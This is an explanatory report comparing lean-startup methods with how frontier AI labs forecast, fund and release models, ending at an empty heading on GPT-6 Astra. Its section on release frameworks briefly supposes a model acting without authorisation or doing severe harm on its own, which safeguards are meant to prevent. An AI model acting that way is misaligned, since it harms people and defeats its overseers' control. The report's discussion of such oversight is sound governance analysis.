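# How frontier AI labs release models, organise and raise money, compared with product startups

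## How product startups and frontier AI labs work

A frontier lab, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available. Both are young companies that rely on investors' money, so people in Silicon Valley tend to measure them against the usual advice for startups, which they fit badly. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told an audience that "OpenAI went against all of the YC advice". YC is Y Combinator, a firm that funds and coaches new companies, and Altman was its president until 2019. *Sam Altman lists the startup rules ChatGPT maker OpenAI broke* (Mollman, 2023) reported the three departures that Altman named. OpenAI took four and a half years to launch a product, was going to need more capital than any startup in Silicon Valley's history, and built its technology "without any idea of who our customers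 were going to be".

Altman later went further in an interview quoted in Rickard's *The Contrarian Strategy of OpenAI*, saying he felt bad enough about the old advice to think of deleting an entire blog. That advice was to launch right away, raise very little money at the start, avoid big research risks and find a market immediately.

### The advice that OpenAI broke

Those rules grew out of a complaint about business plans. For decades, founders would write a plan with a five-year forecast, raise money on it, build the product with little customer input, and only then find out whether anyone wanted it. In *Why the Lean Start-Up Changes Everything*, Steve Blank (2013), a veteran of eight technology startups who went on to teach the subject, dismissed most such plans as fiction. He argued that an established company carries out a business model, while a startup is still looking for one. In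 his view, founders start with only guesses and should check them with potential customers.

Blank called this checking "customer development" and divided it into four stages. Founders first turn their idea into explicit guesses and try a rough product on possible customers. Next they look for firmer evidence of interest, such as early orders or regular use. They spend heavily on marketing and sales only once the guesses hold up, and after that they replace the team that did the searching with ordinary departments. Blank's example was Blue River Technology, whose student founders wanted to build robotic lawn mowers. They talked to more than 100 customers in ten weeks and learned that golf courses did not value the idea. Farmers, however, badly wanted a machine to kill weeds without chemicals, so the founders built one.

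In 2004 Blank invested in a company that Eric Ries had co-founded, on condition that the founders took Blank's course. Ries combined customer development with agile development, the practice of writing software in short repeated cycles. He saw a likeness to Toyota's "lean" manufacturing, which gave the lean startup its name. The lean startup is a method of building a company by testing guesses about customers quickly and cheaply before spending much. Its core is a build-measure-learn loop. As Ries's own firm, Lean Startup Co, teaches it in *The Lean Principles that Build Fast and Nimble Organizations*, a team builds just enough of a product to draw a reaction, measures what customers do with it, and uses the result to choose the next test.

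The team builds a minimum viable product, the simplest version of a product that lets a company test a guess about its customers. Ries (2009), in *Building the Minimum Viable Product*, placed it between two bad habits. Some founders spend five years in secret on a product that customers turn out not to want. Others release anything and do whatever customers ask, which fails because even a few customers will give many different opinions. Ries's rule of thumb was to take the smallest product you can imagine, cut it in half three times, and ship what is left. A company can also do some of the product's work by hand before writing software for it. Employees at Aardvark, a service that passed users' questions to people who could answer them, did the routing themselves. Users could not tell, and the company learned what people asked before it wrote any routing software.

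A founder's guess has to be one that a test could disprove. *Hypothesis-Driven Entrepreneurship* (Eisenmann, Ries and Dillard, 2011), a Harvard Business School teaching note, gives the example of a founder who predicts that a product will spread by word of mouth. A single recommendation would confirm that. The founder would learn more by predicting that every two users will bring in more than one new user within a year, because a test could show this to be false. Ries calls what founders learn this way validated learning, meaning knowledge about the business based on how customers behaved in a test. When a test disproves an important guess, the founders either pivot, which means changing the strategy while keeping the original vision, or close the company.

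Y Combinator's advice was blunter. *The Hardest Lessons for Startups to Learn* (Graham, 2006) told founders to get a first version out fast and improve it based on users' reactions. Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator, had seen many startups die from releasing too slowly and none from releasing too quickly. One reason he gave for releasing early was that founders do not know their users and guess badly about them. Another was that people work harder after a release, because problems that seemed intriguing before it become alarming. *YC's Essential Startup Advice* (Ralston, 2017) still put launching first, even with a mediocre product, and added that founders should keep the team small until they have made something people want. *Startup Playbook* (Altman, 2015), published a month before OpenAI's founding, also urged founders to start with something very simple and "launch it sooner than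 you'd think".

### One turn of the loop

Suppose two founders believe that dentists lose money when patients cancel late, and that clinics would pay for software that offers the empty slot to someone else. They write down two guesses, that the service will fill at least 40% of cancelled slots and that at least five of ten trial clinics will then pay $100 a month. Without writing any software, they run the service for four weeks from a spreadsheet, texting the patients on each clinic's waiting list themselves. The clinics report 120 cancellations and the founders fill 54 of them, or 45%, so the first guess was right. But only two clinics agree to pay at the end of the trial.

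This baseline is the first of three milestones in Ries's lecture slides from LSE (2012). The second is to tune the product. The founders cut the price to $60 and reword the messages, and one more clinic signs up. The third is the decision to pivot or persevere, which comes when such changes stop helping much. The founders talk to receptionists and learn that the problem was patients who failed to turn up, while filling a slot took only a few phone calls.

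So they pivot to a different problem, keeping the clinics and the text messages but sending reminders instead of offers. They run an A/B test, in which users randomly get one of two versions and the company measures their behaviour. Patients miss 12% of appointments with the clinics' old reminder card and 7% with the new text. Seven clinics pay. The founders write proper software only now, after three months and a few thousand dollars. If every guess had been wrong, some patients would have received an unwanted text.

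Real tests are messier, and early results can be misleadingly good. Rent the Runway, which rents out designer dresses online, began with two events for female students. According to Eisenmann and colleagues, about a third of 125 visitors rented a dress at the first, and about three-quarters did at the second, where they could see the dresses but not try them on. The founders then ran a test much closer to the real business, emailing pictures to women who had signed up on the company's website, and only 5% rented. The idea still passed, because 5% met the rate the founders had set beforehand.

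OpenAI's success counts against the method less than Altman's remarks suggest. Blank thought it too grandiose to claim that the method makes any one company succeed, and predicted only that a large group of startups would fail less often with it than without it. A single company that broke the rules and prospered is no evidence against that. Eisenmann and colleagues had also said that the method helps less when society or customers cannot tolerate mistakes, when demand is already certain, or when development takes so long that nobody can launch early. Their example of slow development combined with unknown demand was the Segway, a two-wheeled electric vehicle, and OpenAI was in the same position. They warned founders in that position about escalation of commitment, the tendency to ignore bad news and keep investing once a lot of money has gone in.

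A lean startup can still spend enormous sums, provided that tests have confirmed the demand first. OpenAI reversed that order, spending heavily before it had confirmed demand.

### What a frontier lab makes

The dentists' software is a list of instructions that programmers write and can rewrite the same afternoon. A frontier lab instead gets most of its model's behaviour from training, in which algorithms adjust a vast number of weights, the strengths of the model's internal connections, to improve its outputs. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into stages, which differ widely in cost and in how often a lab can repeat them.

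Pretraining begins once staff have collected and cleaned the data. The model is trained on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. A language model is trained mainly to predict the next piece of a text, and each error leads to a small correction of its weights. A training run of this kind, one continuous process of fitting a model, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has learned a great deal but is awkward to use. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

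The lab then tunes the base model. In supervised fine-tuning, it trains the model further on chosen examples, such as a large set of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and the training process rewards the good ones, which makes similar answers more likely later. The reward may follow the preferences of human judges or come from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right or a program runs. Developers alternate between tuning and testing until the model does what they want. Tuning takes a lot of human labour but usually less computing power than pretraining, although teaching models to reason step by step has increased the computing power it needs. Bengio and colleagues found that by early 2026, gains in ability were coming increasingly from tuning and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. A lab can therefore correct course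 more often than it could through long pretraining runs alone.

A trained model is one part of a product. ChatGPT, for example, is a product that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and other software. A lab can change the chat window every week without changing the models.

People outside a lab can use its model in three ways. The first is through the lab's own app or website. The second is through an application programming interface (API), which lets another company's software send requests to the model on the lab's computers and receive answers. The third is available if the lab publishes the model's weights, which anyone with suitable computers can then download and run. The lab can monitor its app and API for misuse, change the model they use or cut off a customer, but it has no such control over copies of the weights that people have downloaded.

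### OpenAI from research lab to ChatGPT

In December 2015, OpenAI introduced itself as a nonprofit research company "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). Its donors had committed $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2025), Altman recalled that they planned to publish papers and had no product, no plan for one and no business model.

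In Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’* (2025), Altman recalled that in 2016 about 14 people sat in OpenAI's first office, looking at whiteboards and discussing what to work on. They tried teaching software to play video games and to control a robot hand. One researcher, and eventually a team, became interested in language models, and their work led to GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3. OpenAI's staff found GPT-3 impressive but could not think what to do with it. The company also needed much more money to build the next model. According to Mollman, Greg Brockman, another co-founder, remembered a couple of months of writing down ideas, perhaps for something medical or legal. In the end OpenAI sold access to the model itself and hoped that customers would find a use for it.

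OpenAI opened its API in June 2020. *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product* (Vanian, 2020) reported it as the company's first step into the corporate world. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the weights: the income would help pay for research, few customers could have run such large models, and OpenAI could respond to misuse, which it expected but could not predict in detail. It began with a private beta, a trial for chosen customers, and reviewed each application before it could go live. Those reviews partly conflict with Altman's later claim, in the interview that Rickard quotes, that OpenAI did not talk to users for a while after the release, because the company was at least asking customers what they meant to build and who would use it.

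Few customers built much with GPT-3, and Altman remembers copywriting as the only trade in which companies made a real business out of it. But developers kept chatting with the model in the Playground, a web page for trying it out, even though it was terrible at conversation. Lean startup teachers tell founders to watch for this kind of unexpected use. Eisenmann and colleagues write that PayPal started as a way to send money between Palm Pilot handheld computers, and dropped that product when the website built to demonstrate it became far more popular.

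OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in about August 2022 and planned to launch a chatbot with it. Altman came to think that introducing the new model and the chat window together would be too much of a shock, and argued for releasing the chat window first with the weaker GPT-3.5. Most of his colleagues were used to GPT-4 and thought a GPT-3.5 chatbot would not be very good. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, and OpenAI (2022) described it as a free research preview to gather users' feedback.

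Most of this history rests on what Altman remembered years later, after a great success. If his account is roughly right, OpenAI followed the startup rules for the product but not for the model. It noticed what users were already doing and released a version that its own staff found embarrassing, while a better one was waiting. It could not have built GPT-3.5 itself that way, because the model depended on years of research that no customer had asked for.

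### The two patterns

Both columns below are simplified. Some startups cannot launch early. A drug company, for example, has to follow strict rules before it tries a compound on people. Frontier labs also run fast product teams. Altman told Sequoia Capital that OpenAI gives small teams a lot of responsibility and keeps them busy shipping, and that it was probably not yet thinking about the following year's products.

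| | Product startup | Frontier lab |
|---|---|---|
| Source of learning | Customers' behaviour, from the first weeks | Experiments and tests inside the lab, then users after release |
| Cost of one attempt | Days or weeks of a small team's time | Up to hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model; far less for a change to the product around it |
| Reversibility of launch | The company can change or withdraw the product within days | The lab can restrict an app or an API, but cannot recall downloaded weights |
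| Who can be harmed | Mostly customers and investors | Users, and also people who never used the model, such as targets of spam or harassment |
| Source of money | Small early investments, then revenue and larger sums once customers want the product | Donors or large investors before any product exists, then revenue as well |

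## Learning before launch from customers or from small experiments

Startups and frontier labs both try to learn cheaply before spending a lot, startups from customers and labs mostly by training small models. The benefits of customer testing are easier to judge because researchers have studied it in randomised trials.

### What founders gain from testing

In *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, Camuffo, Cordova and colleagues (2020) followed 116 Italian startups for about a year, collecting data at 16 points. Every startup received ten training sessions on getting market feedback and judging whether an idea was feasible. The researchers also taught a randomly chosen group of founders to work like scientists by setting out why their idea should succeed, deriving predictions from that and testing them strictly. The other founders judged their ideas by intuition. The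 founders who worked like scientists earned more revenue and were more likely to pivot to a different idea.

Both groups learned to seek customers' reactions, so the trial measured the value of stating a precise guess beforehand, not the value of talking to customers. In the example of the dentists' software, both groups would have visited the clinics, but only the scientific founders would have decided in advance that five of ten clinics had to pay. Founders without such a number can take two paying clinics as a promising start. In Innovation Growth Lab's *“Confused” or “unimaginative”?*, the researchers attributed the benefit to founders being less likely to pursue a bad idea or to miss a good one.

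Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2024), in *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making*, repeated the work with a larger sample of 759 firms in four randomised trials. The scientific founders were more likely to abandon their idea, which the first trial had not found in its early months. They also tended to pivot a few times, while other founders either never pivoted or kept pivoting.

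The first trial found more pivots, but the working paper for the replication, *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making: Large Scale Replication and Extension*, reported fewer. The finding that founders drop more ideas seems more reliable, and it fits Camuffo and colleagues' explanation that founders who think like scientists search more efficiently and doubt their own theories more. SDA Bocconi, the business school of Bocconi University in Milan, reports that the estimated effects were similar across the trials. However, three of the four original researchers also worked on the replication, so it was not an independent check.

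Koning, Hasan and Chatterji (2022), in *Experimentation and Start-up Performance*, studied many more companies, about 35,000 technology startups, but did not run a trial. They used records of the software on each startup's website to see when it began using an A/B testing tool, then tracked its performance, mainly through website visits. Few startups used such a tool, but those that did performed 30% to 100% better after a year of use. They also launched more products and failed faster when the signs were bad.

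That gain is probably an overestimate for a typical startup. Founders choose whether to buy testing software, and good founders may be more likely to buy it. The researchers could compare a startup with its own past, which helps account for this, but a company may also buy the tool just as it starts to grow for some other reason.

A/B tests also need a lot of users. Suppose 5% of visitors sign up, and the founders want to know whether a new page raises that to 6%. They need about 8,000 visitors for each version of the page to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual standard of statistical significance. Few companies have that many before launch, so founders depend on interviews, trial runs and small samples, which can reveal large effects but tend to miss small ones.

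None of these studies compared startups that tested early with companies that first spent years on research. They are good evidence that a startup should state its guesses and test them, but they don't show whether OpenAI would have done better by looking for customers in 2016.

### Whether customers can judge a new idea

Felin, Gambardella, Stern and Zenger (2020), in *Lean Startup and the Business Model*, objected that fast customer tests push founders towards small ideas. Customers can react only to what they can see and understand, and the ideas that are quickest to show them are usually modest changes to things they already use. On this view, founders need a theory first so that they know which evidence would matter, including evidence that no customer could give them yet.

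Blank and Jonathan Eckhardt, a scholar of entrepreneurship, defended the method in *The Lean Startup as an Actionable Theory of Entrepreneurship* (2023). In their account, founders supply the vision and the guesses, and customers show which guesses are wrong. Ries had also warned against building whatever customers ask for.

This reply answers the charge that customers design the product. It answers the charge of bias less well, because founders with a bold vision may still test only the parts that are easy to test. Gambardella, who helped write the objection, also worked on the Italian trials, which suggest a compromise. The founders who did better in those trials used customer feedback too, but they had a theory before they asked for it.

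OpenAI's early history fits the objection. Few customers found much use for GPT-3 in 2020, and a founder following the usual rules might have concluded that demand was weak and pivoted. But OpenAI's researchers had evidence that larger models would be better and could estimate by how much, which gave the company a reason to continue that did not depend on customers.

### Forecasting a large model from small ones

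Labs usually forecast a model's loss, its average error when it predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to "chocolate", so a probability of 100% gives an error of 0, 50% gives 0.69 and 10% gives 2.30. The loss, which OpenAI calls log-perplexity, is the average error over a long stretch of text. Labs measure it on text held out of the training data, so that a model cannot do well by memorising the answers.

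A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts this error from the computing power, data or size used in training. The version for computing power is:

L(C) = a·C^(−b) + c

L(C) is the predicted loss, and C is compute, the number of calculations used in training. The constant c is the loss that would remain however much compute the lab used, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest of the loss is the reducible error. The constant a is its size when C equals one unit, and b sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows. The lab trains several small models and chooses the values of a, b and c that best fit their losses.

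The exponent b is small for language models. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., OpenAI, 2020) reported a value of about 0.05. At that value, 10,000 times as much compute cuts the reducible error to 63% of what it was, since 10,000^(−0.05) ≈ 0.63. Halving the reducible error would take about a million times as much compute.

To illustrate the forecast, suppose a lab trains three models with 1, 100 and 10,000 units of compute and measures losses of 1.500, 1.294 and 1.131. The first hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.206 and the second by 0.163, about 79% as much. If each further hundredfold increase lowers the loss by 79% as much as the one before, the loss will be about 1.00 at a million units and 0.90 at 100 million. (These figures follow the formula with a = 1, b = 0.05 and c = 0.5.) Together, the three small models use about a hundredth of 1% of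 the compute needed for the 100-million-unit run.

The lab needs a series of models because the results from a single small one can be misleading. Suppose another way of preparing the data has a = 0.9 and b = 0.04, with the same c. At one unit of compute its loss is clearly lower, at 1.40 against 1.50. At 10,000 units it is still slightly lower, at 1.123 against 1.131, but at 100 million units it is higher, at 0.93 against 0.90. A lab that compared the methods using only one small model of each would choose the wrong one for its most expensive run. Rent the Runway's first events were misleading in a similar way, because students rented the dresses in person and the founders learned little about whether women would rent from pictures.

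Labs have made mistakes of this kind. The 2020 formulas implied that a lab with more compute should use most of it for a larger model and much less for more training text. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind then trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. They tested this by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but at a quarter of the size and on over four times as much text. Chinchilla did better on most tests. The industry had spent about two years building models that were too large for their data, partly because of how the earlier experiments had been set up.

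The best-known successful forecast is of GPT-4's final loss. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted the formula to models trained in the same way with up to 10,000 times less compute. Its researchers made the forecast shortly after the GPT-4 run began, without using any results from that run. It came very close to the actual final loss, which they measured on OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data.

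They also tried to forecast how well GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a set of programming problems that a computer marks by running each answer. The researchers left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and recorded their forecasts before training finished. Most were accurate, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. They acknowledged that some abilities were still hard to predict. In one task, for example, a model has to judge whether a bet was wise given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse at this, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

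This was good practice by the standards of the Italian trials, because OpenAI had a theory and stated a number, which could have been wrong, before seeing the result. A forecast also protects a lab against escalation of commitment, which Eisenmann and colleagues saw as a danger in slow projects. If a run departs from the predicted curve, the lab has a reason to stop and look for a fault.

### Where the research compute goes

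Each small run is cheap compared with the final one, but labs run a great many of them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimated how OpenAI's spending on compute in 2024 divided:

| Use of compute | Estimated spending | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments, making training data and other research | About $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Final training runs of released models | About $0.5 billion | 7% |
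| Running models for users | $1.8 billion | 26% |

These numbers are rough. The totals come from press reports about documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the last months of the year. OpenAI had also spread some research costs over several years, which Epoch AI assumed to be two years. The estimate for final runs depends heavily on GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained on 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The low values together give about $130 million, and the high values about $1.2 billion. Even at the top of that range, final runs would account for well under half of the $5 billion spent on research and development.

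Like OpenAI, two Chinese labs spent only a minority of their research compute budgets on final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used documents the labs published when they listed their shares. Final runs took 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax spent $141 million and Z.ai $216 million, against OpenAI's $5 billion. Denain and Wu expected a lab that is behind to spend a larger share on final runs, because it can copy what has worked elsewhere and skip the failed experiments. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to test it properly.

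Besides small test runs, the $4.5 billion paid for basic research, training text generated by models, and models that OpenAI never released. Experiments also use chips less efficiently than final runs, because jobs fail and machines sit idle between jobs, so they account for a smaller share of the computation than of the spending.

The final run has since become an even worse guide to what a model costs to develop. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, but its total development probably took more, since OpenAI's spending on research compute was projected to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had each used fewer than 10^26 calculations in training. Faisal (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that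 this was far less than outsiders had assumed. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, generated data and reinforcement learning need so much of it.

A startup's tests are cheap even when added together. The founders in the dentist example spent a few thousand dollars in total and could stop at any point. Each of a lab's experiments can be cheap relative to the model it informs, but together they cost several times as much as the model. So labs do test before they build, as lean startup teachers recommend, but they still spend billions before they know what they will sell.

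### What a falling loss leaves out

Labs rarely published their loss figures before November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released OpenAI's in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He acknowledged that the figures would help competitors, but published them as part of a proposal that labs agree limits on development based partly on loss. He argued that most AI techniques only harness intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. If he is right, loss is the best single number for a lab to follow.

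Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The figures cover 13 models, all measured on the same held-out text from OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The loss then fell slowly until early 2026, after which it fell about seven times faster, reaching 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. An average loss of 0.99 corresponds to giving the correct next token a probability of about 37%, and 0.761 to about 47%.

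Users saw OpenAI's models improve even in the years when the loss improved slowly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that the chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. In that time OpenAI's models had learned to reason through hard problems step by step. Mowshowitz concluded that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from training after pretraining, which the loss does not measure.

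Kaplan made the same criticism on 4 December 2026, when he published Anthropic's own losses in reply. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But the loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes later. He compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. On that scale Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130. A Chinese account of the post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives these figures:

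| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. The difference is that OpenAI used much more reinforcement learning to teach o1 to reason before answering. Anthropic's models show the same thing on a smaller scale. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, which Kaplan calls 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, all had a loss of 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

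GPT-4.5 is a harder case for anyone who uses loss to plan training. It was probably the most expensive run in Epoch AI's estimate for 2024, and it reached a lower loss than the other models of its time, as scaling laws predict. It still scored below o1. Epoch AI assumed that turning base models into the reasoning models released by early 2025 took only 1% to 30% as much additional compute as training the base models. If that is right, OpenAI gained more ability from a small second stage of training than from a very large first one. The second stage still depends on the first, however. As Raschka puts it, pretraining gives a model knowledge and later training lets the model use it, so better pretraining may improve results only once a lab has added the later training.

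Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress does not show up in a model's loss. He took 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicted each one's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its base model's loss and its release date. The two predicted the scores well. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the pace of the best open models overall. So roughly half of the progress came with lower loss, and the rest from later training and other improvements. Ivanov was unsure whether this would hold for the leading closed models.

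The gains from reinforcement learning are also uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that reasoning models improved two to three times faster than other models on three measures. All three leaned towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reward the model automatically. Progress did not accelerate on a fourth measure, which gave models only five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. Many paying customers do work that is harder to mark, such as legal advice or management, and a lab that forecasts from scores in programming and mathematics may expect too much of its models on such work.

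A lab can forecast its next model's loss, which measures how well the model predicts text, quite precisely and still have little idea which new abilities to expect. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) summarises Pachocki's account, in which OpenAI's models began to produce major results in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. Mowshowitz quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as observing that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki expects further large changes between 0.68 and 0.70, but he wrote, "I don’t know what those capabilities will be" (quoted in Davidmanheim, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, 2026).

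A lab also cannot use this measure to tell whether it is ahead of a rival, because each lab measures loss on its own text and in its own units. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers the average error per token. If two models each make a total error of 90 on the same page, but one divides the page into 100 tokens and the other into 120, their losses are 0.90 and 0.75, even though they predict the page equally well.

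Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the steep fall in 2026 may be partly because OpenAI measured the loss on code, and recent models train on more code. Ivanov's results count against this, at least for open models, because he found much the same relationship on code, web pages and other text. A model's loss can also be bad for reasons that hardly matter to a user. Ivanov's example is a model that never produces the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite on any text containing that letter, but it could be extremely capable.

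None of these numbers measures demand. According to 机器之心, Kaplan argues that customers do not pay for pretraining loss, so a lab could let it get worse at almost no commercial cost. Capability scores are closer to what people buy, since a company with a weaker product will lose customers, but they are still scores on tests. GPT-3.5 has the worst loss of the OpenAI models in these figures, yet it was the model behind ChatGPT, the product that made the company famous. OpenAI's staff could not have predicted from its loss of 0.99 that the public would enjoy talking to it.

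### Whether a small run is a minimum viable product

Small training runs serve some of the same purposes for a lab as a minimum viable product does for a startup. They replace argument with measurement, can show that a favourite idea is wrong, and come before the largest single commitment of money. Labs have one advantage over startups, which is that a small model's loss predicts a large model's loss more accurately than a founder could expect to predict demand from ten dental clinics.

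Unlike a minimum viable product, which tests a guess about customers, a small training run tests a guess about the model. It is more like testing a model wing in a wind tunnel to see whether an aircraft will fly. If the run succeeds, the lab knows that it can build something better, but it has learned nothing about who will pay for it.

The lab also couldn't find out whether customers would want the large model by showing them the small one. Rent the Runway could test its idea with a small stock of dresses because each dress was as good as it would be in the finished business. But a model trained with a ten-thousandth of the compute lacks the abilities that might make the large one worth buying, so customers' indifference to it would be little evidence of how they would respond to the large model.

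OpenAI came closest to a minimum viable product when it let users try its models, first through the GPT-3 API and then with ChatGPT, but by then it had already paid for the expensive work of training them. Training after the base model is built has since become more important, which gives labs more room to work like startups. They can now make several versions from one base model and try each on users before choosing how to develop the model further.

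## How a lab decides that a model can be released

A lab can forecast its next model's loss, but it has to test the trained model to find out what it can do. Some of the model's abilities may be dangerous, such as skill at breaking into computers. The largest labs have therefore set out in advance what they will test for and what they must have in place before a release. These rules are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. All three rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a lab requires stronger safeguards. Safeguards, such as trained refusals, filters, monitoring and security, make it less likely that people will misuse a model or that it will act without authorisation.

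### From the first test to the system card

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each area has two thresholds. A model reaches High if it greatly increases an existing danger, for example by helping someone with basic training to make a known biological weapon. It reaches Critical if it creates a new kind of danger, for example by enabling an expert to design a weapon unlike any known one. OpenAI must have strong enough safeguards before it releases a model that reaches either threshold, and also during development if the model reaches Critical.

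The process starts with capability tests. OpenAI's staff run automated tests on every frontier model they plan to release. They try to measure the most an attacker could get out of the model, so they give it good tools and use a version that rarely refuses, or count its refusals as correct answers. Each test has a mark fixed beforehand, and a score above it suggests that the model may have crossed a threshold. On one set of questions about failed virology experiments, the mark is 31%, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile scores. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored about 56%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It exceeded the mark on three of the four biology tests for the High level, and OpenAI treated it as High.

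Staff put the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group compares the results with the thresholds, but a score does not automatically determine its decision. It can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as a laboratory study or an attack on the model by human experts.

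If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report, on safeguards. They list the ways severe harm could happen, match each one to safeguards, and estimate how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. They consider malicious users separately from a model that does harm on its own. For malicious users, they might argue that the model refuses dangerous requests, that monitoring would catch misuse in time, or that only trusted customers have access. They test these arguments mainly by having people and other models attack the safeguards. OpenAI also brings in outside testers, but promises to do so only when it thinks a release calls for it and good testers are available.

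The advisory group then recommends release, asks for more evidence or proposes stricter conditions. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone they name, makes the final decision. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. When OpenAI releases the model, it also publishes a system card, which is a report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards.

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new laws in California and the European Union, although it still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The new document covers much smaller harms, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI commits not to release a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, and it judges that level case by case. The document also says that when OpenAI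 could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, it treated the model as if it had, a practice that became important with Astra.

### Who has the last word

The table compares the rules as the three labs published them, within a few months of each other, in 2025. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised theirs.

| | OpenAI (April 2025) | Anthropic (May 2025) | Google DeepMind (February 2025) |
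|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | The Safety Advisory Group | Staff who report on abilities and safeguards, with comments from other experts | Staff who write a safety case, an argument that the risk is acceptable |
| Who decides | The chief executive or someone the chief executive names | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company review bodies, such as the AGI Safety Council |
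| Who can object | A board committee can review the decision, the board can reverse it, and any employee can report a violation | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, see the decision before release, and employees can report violations anonymously | The review bodies can find the safety case inadequate |
| What release requires | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk once a model is High | The security and deployment standards that match the threshold reached | An adequate safety case for each threshold reached |

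At all three companies, the people who decide whether to release a model work for the company that built it and hopes to sell it. OpenAI's advisory group also has limited power. The company's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and can decide without it. Only the board can overrule the chief executive.

The wording also leaves OpenAI a lot of room, because the company decides for itself when safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from the time, criticised this as not "much of a commitment" because it settled so little about the level of assurance required. It also noted that OpenAI had not yet decided how to handle a Critical model. Under the framework, the company had to halt further development of such a model until it had specified safeguards and security good enough for that level. OpenAI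 had no Critical model at the time and expected to update the framework before it had one, and sixteen months later it had to decide what to do about Astra.

### GPT-6 Astra from 7 August to 3 September 2026

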